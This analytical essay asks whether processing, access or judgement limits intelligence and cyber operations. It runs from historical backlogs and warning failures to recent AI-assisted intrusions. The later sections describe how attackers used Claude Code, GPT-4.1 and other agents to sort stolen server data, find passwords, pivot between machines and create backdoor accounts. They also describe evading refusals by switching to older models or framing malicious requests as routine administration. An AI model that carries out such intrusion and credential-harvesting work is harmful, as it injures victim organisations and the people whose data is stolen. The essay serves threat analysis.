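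The FBI therefore had a working triage system that put terrorism first and spies second. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that the counterterrorism backlog in March 2005 included no hours from cases in the highest of the FBI's five priority levels. However, 72% of the 8,354 hours that the FBI counted in that backlog came from cases in the second-highest level.

The bureau's case for storing unheard recordings also has a weakness, because nobody can search a recording for a name until a person or a machine has transcribed it. Text was easier to handle. Privacy SOS noted that the FBI had reviewed all 4.8 million pages of foreign-language text it collected from 2006 to 2008, though it had not reviewed 14.2 million of 46 million electronic files.

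The auditors warned that unreviewed material raised the risk of missing something important. They did not link any particular attack or undetected spy to the backlog in their published findings, but this is weak reassurance, because evidence of a missed plot could be on a recording that no one has heard.

### Drone video and the origin of Project Maven

By 2009 the US Air Force had a similar problem with video. The *New York Times* reported that Air Force drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded about 24 years' worth of video that year, nearly three times as much as in 2007. Lieutenant General David Deptula, then the Air Force's intelligence chief, said the service would soon be "swimming in sensors and drowning in data". Analysts watched live feeds in shifts, typing descriptions of what they saw, and had little time to review old footage.

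In February 2010 an American helicopter attack killed as many as 23 Afghan civilians after a drone crew followed their convoy for hours and reported it as a military target. Military officials later told the *New York Times* that information overload was one cause. Analysts had seen and reported children in the convoy, but the team was also handling dozens of text messages and radio exchanges. The failure was in judgement under pressure, and more detections on the screen could have made it worse.

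Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work started the Pentagon's Project Maven with a memorandum he signed on 26 April 2017. Its first task was to automate part of the analysis of drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. The team trained computer vision models to find and label 38 classes of object, so that analysts would no longer have to watch hours of footage to spot a vehicle. By December 2017 American forces were using the first version in the Middle East.

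Maven automated the processing stage of the intelligence cycle and left judgement to people. The Pentagon chose this as an early large use of modern AI, which shows that it believed processing was its bottleneck. That belief is weaker evidence than a measured saving would be, but the Pentagon knew how its analysts spent their time and could have started by collecting more video instead.

### What insiders wrote about data overload

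Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists thousands of the agency's internal documents in 2013, along with many from its British counterpart, GCHQ. In 2015 the news site *The Intercept* published a set, including several short columns from an internal newsletter, in which NSA employees complained of having too much data. One analyst warned in 2011 of "collective paralysis" in the face of too many choices, and the title of another piece referred to a "tsunami" of intercepts. These are opinions, and journalists hostile to mass surveillance selected them. But the writers had no outside audience to impress, and their colleagues could see the same data.

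British documents that *The Intercept* published in 2016 describe a programme called Preston, which intercepted the communications of people under investigation in Britain. In one six-month period it collected more than five million items, and the authorities never viewed 97% of them. A report from 2010 warned that MI5, the domestic security service, was collecting significantly more than it could fully exploit, and that it might fail to find life-saving intelligence in data it already had. Another report from that year attributed this to a lack of staff and tools. Outside the highest-priority cases, investigators received unfiltered internet data and often had no time to go through it.

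The British figure of 97% unread isn't comparable to the FBI's 25%, because most of what a suspect's internet connection carries is of no interest to anyone, and a good filter would discard it too. The worrying part of the British account is that the investigators lacked such a filter. An attacker with a stolen mail archive starts with the same sorting problem.

Official reviews had made the same general complaint long before. In 1971 James Schlesinger, then a White House budget official, reviewed American intelligence for President Nixon and found that its size and cost had risen impressively but its products had not improved to match. In 1996 the Aspin-Brown commission, which Congress had set up to reassess intelligence after the Cold War, again found that collection was growing faster than analysis could keep up. The problem had persisted through large changes in technology and budgets,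 so a shortage of computers can't be the whole explanation. Analysts' lower status may be part of it. The Joint Inquiry reported a perception in some parts of the intelligence agencies that analysts mattered less to counterterrorism than the people who ran operations. If analysis became cheaper, an agency with that attitude could respond by collecting still more.

### The personnel files that computers could read

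In the best-known theft of data for espionage, hackers copied records from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency, in 2014 and 2015. They took background investigation files on 21.5 million people, most of whom had applied for a job that required a check. They also took personnel records of 4.2 million current and former federal employees and 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. Applicants for a security clearance fill in a form about their relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and past addresses, so the stolen files described the private lives of many people with access to secrets.

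James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, publicly called China the leading suspect, but China denied responsibility. American officials have also blamed Chinese hackers for stealing data on nearly 79 million people from the health insurer Anthem, on about 147 million from the credit bureau Equifax, and on hundreds of millions of guests from the hotel company Marriott. The US Justice Department brought charges over the Anthem and Equifax thefts.

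No team of readers could go through records on that scale, but much of the information was in databases with a labelled field for each name, date and number. An ordinary program can match a passport number in a hotel record to one in a personnel file without interpreting either record. In 2015 the *Washington Post* reported, citing unnamed officials, that the CIA had withdrawn officers from the American embassy in Beijing as a precaution. The stolen files covered State Department staff but not CIA employees, so Chinese intelligence could compare them with a list of embassy "diplomats" and look for missing names.

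The fullest account of how China used stolen data is a three-part series by the journalist Zach Dorfman, published in *Foreign Policy* in December 2020. He interviewed more than three dozen current and former American officials, most of whom he did not name. They said that from about 2013, Chinese intelligence was quickly identifying undercover CIA officers who flew to countries in Africa and Europe, in some cases as soon as the officers passed through passport control. The officials believed that China did this by combining stolen databases, including travel records. They also said that Chinese intelligence agencies gave data to the country's large technology companies to process, because the companies had better computing capacity and more engineers.

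The OPM files can't explain the earliest cases, in 2013. According to a 2016 report by the House oversight committee's Republican majority, the hackers copied the background investigation files in the summer of 2014, so China must have relied on other data or on human sources before then. The claim about technology companies also rests mainly on unnamed American officials, who spoke while the US government was pressing its allies to distrust those companies. Dorfman's account is good evidence of what American intelligence believed, but outsiders have no Chinese document that confirms it.

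If the account is right, it supports the claim that analysis can change what a spy service achieves, because the same records would have been nearly useless to a service that could only read them one at a time. It would also show that a well-resourced state could do some of this work years before current AI models existed. For neat tables of names and passport numbers, a language model may add only modestly to what an ordinary database can do. By contrast, no program of the time could work out what was in most of the FBI's recordings or MI5's unfiltered internet data.

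## Cases where access or judgement was the limit

A backlog shows that a service collected more than it could read, but not that reading the rest would have changed anything. In several of the best-documented intelligence failures, faster reading would have made little difference because analysts either had almost nothing to read or read the crucial item and did not believe it.

### The Soviet ciphers that went dark in 1948

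After the Second World War, American codebreakers could read messages from the Soviet armed forces, police and industry. Over a period of months in 1948, they lost access to every one of these systems, a loss they called "Black Friday". Hatch and Benson (2000), in *The SIGINT Background*, a history for the NSA, describe it as perhaps the most significant intelligence loss in American history and attribute it to William Weisband, a Soviet agent who worked among the codebreakers as a Russian speaker. The online magazine CrimeReads names the British liaison officer Kim Philby as a likely second culprit.

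Extra linguists would have had nothing from those systems to translate, and neither would a machine.

The Korean War is close to a test of whether unread material matters. When North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, the American codebreaking agency had about 200 unprocessed North Korean messages and the equivalent of two people working on North Korea. In 1952, when it had more staff, the agency went back through its unprocessed intercepts from June 1950 and found no message that would have given advance warning. One of the earliest messages about the war dated from 27 June, two days after the invasion, and nobody translated it until October.

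Instant translation would therefore have given no warning from this material. The agency might have had better material if it had assigned more than two listening positions to internal North Korean traffic. Access was the limit in Korea partly because American officials had chosen not to seek more of it. They ranked Korea low on the list of subjects they wanted covered, and the few listening stations in the Pacific were busy with other targets, mainly China.

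### Too few sources on Iraq's weapons

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had biological weapons, probably had chemical weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme. President George W. Bush appointed a commission, often called Robb-Silberman after its chairmen, to find out what had gone wrong.

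The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq starts its explanation of the intelligence failure with how little the agencies had collected. One senior policymaker told the commission that they were "running on fumes". After United Nations inspectors left in 1998, the CIA had no dedicated sources of its own on Iraqi weapons, and by 2001 it had only a handful of Iraqi sources on any subject. Intercepted communications yielded almost nothing useful. Nearly everything the agencies knew about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

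Better access to Iraq's leadership might not have corrected the American assessment of its weapons. Probably only six or seven senior officials knew of Saddam Hussein's decision to halt his weapons programmes, and his own generals were surprised when he told them in late 2002 that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Before then, an American spy among those generals could have sincerely reported that Iraq had them.

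The analysts also misjudged the evidence they had. Iraq was buying aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for enriching uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts knew this but treated the rocket explanation as a cover story. Several human sources said before the war that Iraq had no banned weapons, but intelligence officers took this for disinformation. A search engine could have found the rocket specifications and the denials, but the analysts already had both and had discounted them.

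The commission thought these errors of judgement mattered so much because the agencies had collected little intelligence. With more sources, one fabricator would have carried less weight. The limits in Iraq were therefore both access and judgement, not processing.

### Attack plans that officials read and dismissed

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel and took its army by surprise. The Agranat Commission (1974), Israel's official inquiry, found that military intelligence had received numerous warnings in the days before and explained them away. Its research department held to what it called "the conception", a theory that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to paralyse Israel's main airfields, and that Syria would attack only together with Egypt. Intelligence officers therefore mistook the build-up on the borders, the largest yet, for an exercise in Egypt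 and a defensive deployment in Syria. On 5 October they still rated the probability of war as low.

American analysts had detailed evidence too. CIA historian Matthew Penney reviews it in the agency's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013). A CIA report of 29 September set out a Syrian plan to seize the Golan Heights with at least four divisions along an 80-kilometre front. Another, from mid-September, warned that the troops would move into position under the guise of training. Yet on 4 October the American agencies judged a major war unlikely. They had reasonable grounds for this, since Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had threatened war many times in two years without starting one, and it seemed safe to assume that Israel would know if it was in danger.

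Israeli intelligence had also discouraged dissent. An officer was reprimanded for warning shortly before the war that Syria would attack, according to Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*, a news report on the commission's declassified records.

The director of Israeli military intelligence changed his mind only in the early hours of 6 October, when new intelligence persuaded him that war would start that evening. It started four hours earlier than he expected. One sufficiently direct report had convinced him when many ambiguous ones had not, so better access could still correct a mistaken assessment. But that assessment had also limited access, because he saw too little danger to justify additional measures that might have revealed more. The Agranat Commission criticised him for not using them.

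On 7 October 2023, gunmen led by the Palestinian group Hamas killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel. The *New York Times* reported in November that Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's plan more than a year before the attack. The document, about 40 pages long, described a barrage of rockets, drones to disable the cameras and automated guns on the border, and fighters crossing on paragliders, on motorcycles and on foot. It gave no date, and Israeli officers considered the plan beyond Hamas's abilities.

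In July 2023 an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit noticed that a Hamas training exercise closely matched Hamas's attack plan. A colonel dismissed her scenario as imaginary. AI makes it easier to connect a new report to an old document, but the analyst had already done that three months before the attack, and the colonel would still have had to accept the connection if a model had made it.

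### Signals, noise and the people who decide

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic account of such failures. In her usage, a signal is evidence that points to a particular danger or enemy intention, and noise is competing evidence that is irrelevant or points the wrong way. She argued that the Americans had plenty of signals before the Japanese attack but failed to pick them out of the noise. The signals are easy to see afterwards because the outcome shows which evidence mattered.

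Her argument supports the claim about AI less than it first seems to. Picking signals out of noise sounds like triage, but much of the noise she describes was material that a filter could not safely discard. Tokyo's request for the positions of warships in Honolulu was a signal of an air raid, yet Japan was also asking about ships in other ports, and a diligent navy might want such details for many reasons. Before the Korean War, American codebreakers saw large Soviet shipments of bandages and medicines to North Korea and Manchuria. They also saw Soviet listeners suddenly take a strong interest in South Korean communications. Hatch and Benson judge that these activities made sense only in hindsight. In early 1951, with the war already under way, the agency put together this and other evidence of military activity, and it still did not amount to a clear warning.

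Whether an item is a signal depends on which explanation is true, and a filter has to assume one. If someone had asked a model in September 1973 to flag evidence of war and discount routine exercises, the instruction to discount exercises could have led it to discard evidence of the coming attack. Asking the model to argue for a rival explanation would be more useful, but the reader could still reject the argument.

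In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the American political scientist Richard Betts argued that major intelligence failures came mainly from the psychology of leaders rather than from analysts who missed relevant data. He was pessimistic about reform because evidence is ambiguous and the people who must act on it have mixed motives. A procedure that guards against one mistake can also encourage another. For instance, if officers report every possible attack, their superiors will learn to ignore the warnings.

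The Israeli inquiry assigned blame differently. It held the director of military intelligence and his head of research primarily responsible for the mistaken evaluation, and also recommended dismissing the army's chief of staff. It cleared the defence minister of direct personal responsibility because he had acted on his advisers' assessment, and praised the prime minister's decision to mobilise. The disagreement is partly about where analysis ends and decision begins, since the director's confidence shaped both. The 2023 case also fits Betts's argument imperfectly, because the *New York Times* could not establish whether Israel's top political leaders had seen the plan. Whether the analysts, the generals or the ministers were most at fault, slow reading was not the problem, because the reports had reached people who could have drawn the right conclusion.

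### More information for eight horse-race experts

Richards Heuer spent years at the CIA applying psychology to these mistakes. His book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles he wrote for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986. In one chapter, *Do You Really Need More Information?*, he questioned the assumption that lack of information is the main obstacle to accurate judgement. His leading evidence was an experiment on eight experienced horse-race handicappers, people who predict results from a horse's record.

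The experimenters showed each handicapper a list of 88 kinds of information, such as the weight a horse would carry and its jockey's record. He chose the 5 he most wanted, then the 10, the 20 and the 40. He then received real data from 40 past races, with nothing to identify the horses, and ranked the likely top five finishers in each. He did this four times per race, with 5, 10, 20 and finally 40 items, and stated his confidence each time.

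All eight handicappers became more confident as they received more information, but their average accuracy did not change. Three became less accurate, two improved and three stayed the same. Collins reports in *Additional information* that they picked 17% of the winners at every level of information, in races of ten horses where guessing would yield 10%. With 5 items of information they expected to be right 19% of the time, which was about correct, but with 40 items they expected to be right more than 30% of the time.

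The experiment was small and still under way when the psychologist Paul Slovic presented it in a 1973 talk, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*. According to an extract from the talk, which a blog posted as *Study of Horse Handicappers* (2020), when the handicappers judged the same races a second time, their rankings changed more with a lot of information than with a little. The design was also biased, because each man received the items he valued most first, so the later ones were less useful. Predicting the same race four times may also have raised his confidence by itself.

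Other studies, however, had similar results. Heuer describes one in which 32 psychologists read a patient's life history in four instalments and answered 25 questions after each. Their confidence rose strongly, but their accuracy barely changed. Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, found in three studies that confidence grew more than accuracy. Hall and colleagues (2007), in *The illusion of knowledge*, found that basketball fans who bet real money earned less when they knew the teams' names, though they believed the names helped.

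None of these experiments involved AI summaries, so applying their findings to AI takes some inference. A model that summarises every document in an archive may make its user more confident in an answer without improving the answer. In its review of intelligence on Iraq, the WMD Commission observed that a daily run of short reports on one topic could look like confirmation even when every report came from the same source. Fifty AI summaries of emails that all repeat one executive's guess could have the same effect.

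But the handicappers were also no less accurate with 5 items than with 40. A model that reduces a huge archive to the few documents that matter could save most of the reading without reducing accuracy. It would have to choose as well as those experts did, and they knew what they were looking for. It could also check whether 50 emails all trace back to one person, a tedious task that a program can do fairly mechanically. The danger is in using easy analysis to give the person who decides more to read.

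Heuer accepted that extra information sometimes improves accuracy, and that contradictory information can lower confidence. He argued that new information matters when it corrects a fact on which the judgement depends or changes the analyst's understanding of how the facts fit together, but most of what reaches an analyst does neither.

### When a thief needs only a password

Heuer distinguishes between two types of analysis. In data-driven analysis, people broadly agree on how to reach the answer, so its accuracy depends on complete and correct data. His example is judging whether a military division is ready to fight. In conceptually driven analysis, such as predicting what a foreign leader will do, the answer depends at least as much on the analyst's theory as on the data. This distinction offers a reply to all these cases, because Pearl Harbor, the 1973 war and the Hamas attack all involved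 the second kind of question.

Many attackers are not limited by judgement, because they need to find a specific item rather than understand the victim's strategy. A thief looking through stolen mail may need only a password, an account number or the date of a large payment. Secret police may want the name of whoever sent a document to a journalist. The thief can also test a password by trying it, whereas Heuer noted that intelligence analysts get little systematic feedback on whether they were right. Secret police often can't test a name so easily, but they may tolerate mistakes because the person they arrest suffers the consequences.

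The famous failures are also a skewed sample. Governments appoint commissions after surprise attacks, where the failure was in predicting an enemy's decision. No commission investigates whether an intruder found a useful password in stolen files or missed it because he stopped reading. The literature on warning therefore covers the hardest questions in intelligence much more thoroughly than ordinary theft.

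Still, a question of fact can be limited by access. If the password is not in the stolen mail, no amount of reading will produce it. The historical cases support the bottleneck claim for some tasks much better than for others:

| Task | Cases | Usual limit | Support for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names or other definite facts in a large collection | CIA watchlist reports after 2001 | Time and attention for searching | Strong |
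| Transcribing and translating large volumes | Berlin Tunnel, FBI recordings | Qualified linguists | Strong for output, weaker for results |
| Warning of an attack from unread messages | Honolulu 1941, Korea 1950, September 2001 | Processing, but also collection and judgement | Weak |
| Learning a well-guarded secret | Soviet ciphers 1948, Iraq before 2003 | Access | Little or none |
| Predicting an opponent's decision | Israel 1973 and 2023 | Judgement | Little or none |

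A single operation can involve several of these tasks. The spies who stole the email of Norvane, the invented shipbuilder, can search it for a definite fact, such as the 410 million kroner figure in the finance director's email. They also have to predict whether the board will hold to that figure, and having more emails may only make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer.

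## Sorting what an intruder finds inside a network

Intruders can often use a password found in one batch of stolen files to steal another. They therefore start analysing what they steal long before they have the data they came for, when most of the material is about the victim's machines rather than its business.

### Three hundred unfamiliar machines

Suppose Norvane, the invented shipbuilder, has 300 machines on its internal network. The hackers break into the bid manager's computer and know almost nothing about the other 299, which may have names like "osl-ap-07". They want the finance director's mail, but they don't know which machine holds it or what the passwords on the first computer give access to.

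Intruders begin by gathering useful information about each machine they can reach: the programs it runs, the network connections it accepts, its settings files and logs, the accounts people use on it, and any stored passwords or digital keys. A single machine can yield thousands of lines of such text, most of it routine. Sorting means working out from the text what each machine does, such as handling mail, running the payroll or backing up the other machines.

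Ranking is harder, because a machine can be valuable for the data it holds, as a payroll database is, or for the access it gives to other machines. An administrator's computer may hold no useful intelligence but store the passwords to 50 other machines. Hackers call using one machine to reach another a pivot. They also have to weigh the risk of each attempt, since a failed login can set off an alarm. The operator ends up with a short list of which machines to try next, why they matter and what might give access to them.

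Skilled intruders did all this before AI, and free software already maps which accounts can log in to which machines on a Windows network. That software needs data in a standard format, but a language model can also read a settings file that a Norvane engineer wrote years ago and find the password in it. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking*, on two hacking campaigns in Latin America, describes AI agents finding user names, internal addresses and passwords in such files almost immediately, which previously took a slow manual review.

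### 305 servers and 2,597 reports

One of those campaigns is the best-documented case of AI sorting what intruders found. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, attackers broke into at least nine Mexican government bodies, including the federal tax authority, several state governments and a water utility. The Israeli startup Gambit Security outlined the breach in February, in *Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play* (2026), and published a technical report in April.

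The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run about 75% of the commands on the victims' systems, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to do most of the sorting. At the tax authority, a 17,550-line program collected descriptions of 305 internal servers and sent them to GPT-4.1, which returned 2,597 structured reports.

SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), another security firm's summary of the technical report, lists running programs, open network connections, settings, passwords and login keys among the inputs. Portnox, which sells network access controls, adds that the reports scored each server's usefulness as a pivot to other machines and listed ways to attack it. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) quotes Gambit's strategy chief, Curtis Simpson, as saying the reports showed the operator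 "exactly which internal targets to attack next and what credentials to use".

The reports were therefore mainly about machines rather than taxpayers. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican* describes them as explanations of how the government had set up its servers. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes the model as making sense of stolen documents, a description that fits the listed inputs poorly.

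Reading 2,597 reports at five minutes each would take a person 216 hours, or 27 eight-hour days, and the campaign lasted about seven weeks. The attackers apparently didn't try to read them all, and Live Science reports that they fed the reports back to Claude, the model carrying out the break-ins. Gambit counted 1,088 prompts from the attackers in the whole campaign, according to Hackread. That is fewer than half the number of reports, so most reports cannot have led to a human instruction of their own.

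Trend Micro found that the attackers also kept a folder of notes for each victim. Claude wrote down what it had done and found, and read the notes at the start of a later session to pick up unfinished work. People still supervised Claude and interrupted it when it went in the wrong direction.

What the attackers found also influenced which organisations they attacked. They wanted government employees' identities and asked Claude where else they could find them, which led Simpson to suggest that some of the break-ins were opportunistic.

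The attackers who broke into the water utility, which serves the Monterrey area, had shown no interest in industrial equipment. While surveying the utility's office network for them, Claude found a server connecting it to the systems that monitor the water supply, recognised the server's importance and recommended it as a target. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security firm Dragos, puts this within hours of the attackers' entry. Claude then compiled likely passwords and tried them, without success, and Dragos found no sign that the attackers ever reached the industrial systems. Dragos concluded that AI had contributed no new hacking techniques, but that it mattered because it cut the time and skill needed to process what the attackers had gathered and to spot the industrial equipment.

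### How much rests on Gambit's word

Other firms have confirmed much of the story. Trend Micro found a server that the attackers had left exposed and read their conversations with Claude, which covered break-ins at six Mexican government bodies between 27 December and 4 January. It later matched technical traces to those in Gambit's report. Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts involved. Dragos examined more than 350 of the attackers' files, though at Gambit's request.

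Gambit is the only original source for the figures of 305 servers and 2,597 reports. OpenAI said its tools had refused the hacker's attempts to break its rules, which is hard to reconcile with thousands of completed reports. Perhaps GPT-4.1 refused openly malicious requests but accepted server descriptions that looked like ordinary administration. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems.

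Gambit's own account also calls for some caution. In February it blamed "a small group of individuals", while SOCRadar and Hackread, summarising the April report, describe a single operator. Gambit counted 195 million stolen "identities" from a country of roughly 130 million people, so the total must include companies, dead people or duplicates. It also made the breach public on the day it announced $61 million in funding.

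Most importantly, the evidence includes no comparison with the same work done without AI. The inventory that Hackread quotes gives the number of reports, scripts and commands, but not how often a recommended route worked. Portnox wrote that the analysis took hours instead of the weeks a team would have needed, but gave no measurement. An attacker without AI might have studied only the 20 most promising servers. Whatever the gain, it did not require the best AI available, since GPT-4.1 was well behind OpenAI's strongest models by December 2025.

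### How GTG-1002 sorted passwords and secrets

A few months earlier, in mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, using Claude Code in a similar way against about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Anthropic estimates in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the major steps, such as using stolen passwords to move further into a network.

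In one successful break-in, Claude mapped the victim's network and picked out the high-value systems, including databases. It tested stolen passwords to see which services each one opened. At a technology company, Claude searched databases, identified proprietary information and sorted its findings by intelligence value.

Anthropic described one database theft step by step. Claude worked on it for two to six hours and a human operator for 5 to 20 minutes. Claude logged in with a stolen password, copied the table of user accounts and identified the accounts with the most privileges. It created a new account as a back door and downloaded the results. Then it sorted the data by sensitivity and usefulness and wrote a summary, which the operator used to approve what to keep. Identifying privileged accounts helps an intruder get further into the network, while sorting the data by intelligence value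 serves whoever ordered the operation.

The 80 to 90% figure is the share of the work Claude did. It doesn't measure uplift, because a well-resourced state group could have given the same work to people, and Anthropic did not estimate how long they would have taken. Anthropic inferred that Claude was analysing stolen information partly because far more data went in than text came out, but reading long lists of scan results would produce the same pattern. Anthropic named no victims. It also found that Claude sometimes invented findings, so the operators had to check its results.

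### Agents that choose their own next step

By the summer of 2026, a criminal was running much the same process with very little supervision. Eyal Sela, Gambit's head of threat intelligence, reconstructed the campaign from the criminal's server. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) reports 105 attacks launched between 10 and 15 September and at least 27 companies compromised to some degree. According to the criminal's records, a completed scan cost $25.46 on average.

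The software chose each step based on what it had just found. In one attack, the agents read one-time login codes in a retailer's database and used them to enter the administrators' website. From there they took over the server, found a password on a shared drive for the company's blog, and moved on to the blog's server. The human operator mostly typed short instructions in Chinese. The operator even left it to the main agent to judge whether a target was worth pursuing, telling it to read a report on the target's weaknesses and asking whether there was "anything worth doing here".

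Sela relied partly on the agents' own logs and warned that some details could be wrong, though he had checked a substantial share against stolen data and altered websites. The main agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models had refused the operator's requests, and the others ran on Chinese models. Similarly, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that only one of the company's cases from December 2025 to August 2026 involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and in that case someone was trying to copy a model's abilities. The documented cases may therefore understate how well the newest models could sort through a network's contents.

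### Dividing the credit between analysis and access

In all these cases, access produced data, analysis of the data produced a password or a route, and the password or route produced more access. A simple model shows what this loop does to the question of uplift. Suppose each machine that intruders enter contains, on average, m leads to machines they have not yet entered. They spot a share s of those leads in time, and they manage to use a share t of the ones they spot. Each machine then opens, on average,

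R = m × s × t

further machines. If R is below 1, the intrusion dies out, and the expected number of machines entered, counting the first, is 1 / (1 − R). If R is above 1, the intrusion can keep spreading until it runs out of new machines. Better analysis raises s, and better hacking raises t. With two leads per machine and invented values for the rest:

| AI helps with | s | t | R | Machines entered |
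|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Analysis only | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Access only | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.28 | Potentially most of the network |

Help with access or analysis alone adds three machines, but the two together can open hundreds. Whichever is counted first gets credit for three machines, and the other gets credit for the rest. An experiment with matched teams could measure the joint gain but not how much of it came from each stage.

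The number of leads, m, depends largely on the victim. Trend Micro saw some of the Mexican attackers' intrusions fail because the AI agent couldn't find a route to another machine, and it credited the victims' strong security settings. Sorting doesn't help when m is close to zero. In another case, t was the weak factor. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, watched intruders at a Mexican transport organisation in April 2026 who knew which password files they wanted but repeatedly failed to copy them.

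Initial access can also come from another source. The criminals described in The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026) already had passwords or another way in when they started using an AI agent.

Some analysis does not lead to further access, so the two stages remain partly separable. For example, the email in which Norvane's finance director states a floor of 410 million kroner does not help the intruder get into any other machine. A workable rule is to credit the gain to both stages if the result of the analysis helps the intruder reach another system, and to analysis alone if it answers the question behind the operation.

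The Mexican case clearly supports the modest claim that AI gives attackers substantial help with analysis. Investigators recovered the attackers' instructions, their program and its output, and there was more sorting than a small group could comfortably have done by hand. But without a comparison, the size of that help remains a guess.

Whether AI helps more with analysis than with access depends on which of the two includes sorting. Trend Micro matched the Mexican attackers' methods to 27 techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK database. Seven, more than under any other heading, came under "discovery", which means learning about the victim's systems. Anyone tallying AI's uses by these headings would count that work as part of the break-in. In its January 2024 assessment, Britain's NCSC similarly overlooked how analysis can help with a break-in. It expected AI to give minimal or no help with moving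 between machines over the next two years, but the Mexican attackers were getting such help before the two years were up, largely because a model could read what they had collected.

The boldest claim is that AI changes what attackers can achieve mainly through analysis. Better sorting is one way this could happen, because it can change how many systems an intruder reaches as well as how quickly someone reads the stolen data. But reaching those extra systems still depends on access. At the water utility, the target was correctly chosen, but the intruder could not get into it. The Mexican attackers' most ambitious product needed both analysis and access. SOCRadar reports that they built a service that drew live data from the tax authority's systems and used it to forge tax certificates.

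## Finding what is valuable in stolen mail and files

A stolen password is valuable as soon as it gets thieves into another machine, but most stolen mail doesn't give them access to anything. To gain from it, they have to find secrets that a government wants, prices that a rival can undercut, or material they can use to extort money from the victim.

### From 600,000 messages to one page

The hackers who stole 600,000 messages from Norvane, the fictional shipbuilder, need to find one number for their minister. They start by filtering. A program can delete newsletters, calendar notices and exact copies without anyone reading them. It can usually delete the earlier emails in a thread too, because the last one often quotes them all. A search program or a language model then picks out the messages that seem relevant to the bid, and the service translates them. A model that reads Norwegian can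 filter before translation, so the service doesn't have to translate irrelevant messages.

The next step is extraction, which means pulling specific facts from the text, such as who named a figure, when, and what it referred to, and putting them in a table. The table can show things that no single message does, such as a fall in the finance director's figure from 430 million kroner to 410 million in a month.

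Someone must then estimate what each fact is worth. The finance director's figure counts for more than a sales assistant's guess, and its value also depends on who stole it. A minister can use the figure to undercut the bid, while a criminal can only sell it or threaten to publish it, and might earn more from an embarrassing email about a board member. Finally, someone writes the report and attaches the original messages so that a reader can check them.

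The losses at each stage compound. If filtering keeps 90% of the important messages, extraction captures 90% of the facts in them, and ranking puts 90% of those facts near the top, then about 73% of the important facts (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) reach the report.

### Searching for words and reading for meaning

The older way to filter is keyword search. A program indexes which messages contain each word, then answers any query almost instantly and at almost no cost. It can also look for patterns, such as the 16 digits of a payment card. But the user has to guess the right words. The finance director's sentence, "Vi kan nok gå ned til 410", doesn't contain the Norwegian word for "tender" or "price". A search for "410" would find it, but only someone who already knew the answer would search for that number. A search for "tender" would return thousands of messages, because half the company was working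 on one.

A language model receives the question together with the message and can recognise an answer that shares no words with the question. Carlini and colleagues measured how much this helps by comparing models with data loss prevention software, which companies use to stop staff from leaking sensitive information. Some of their tests used the mail and telephone recordings of Enron, the bankrupt energy company, and others used scanned government files about the assassination of President Kennedy and pictures from the web.

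| Material | What the model found | What older software found | Cost of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a million emails, searched for passwords | Over 600, with precision above 95% | Just over 300, with precision just below 70% | $60–100 |
| 83,741 scanned pages, searched for social security numbers | 708 correct numbers among 767 flagged | 142 | Not reported |
| 680 telephone and meeting recordings | Three clearly incriminating conversations | Not tested | Up to $15 |
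| A million web images, searched for private financial details | 12 real cases among 210 flagged | Not tested | About $10,000 |

A model is well suited to finding passwords because people write them in so many ways. Its advantage was smaller for card numbers, which have a fixed form. Carlini and colleagues calculated that the model was worth its extra cost if a password was worth more than 40 cents or a card number more than $4.48. If the extra cost was the same in both cases, the model must have found about 11 times as many extra passwords as extra card numbers. Their calculation left out the labour of weeding out false alarms. Including it would have favoured the model, which raised far fewer.

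The gap between the two methods is a more useful result than the number of passwords, which doesn't apply to a modern company because people email passwords much less often than they did in 2002.

That gap widened in some other languages. The researchers used software to translate 1,000 Enron documents, half of which contained passwords. The older tool did about as well in French, German, Russian and Spanish as in English, but it found roughly 100 fewer passwords in Japanese and only 21 in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin. The model's results varied by no more than 6% from language to language. A spy service with one Arabic-speaking target could close much of this gap by writing a list of Arabic keywords. The model is more useful to a criminal with victims in 40 countries, who would otherwise need a list for each language.

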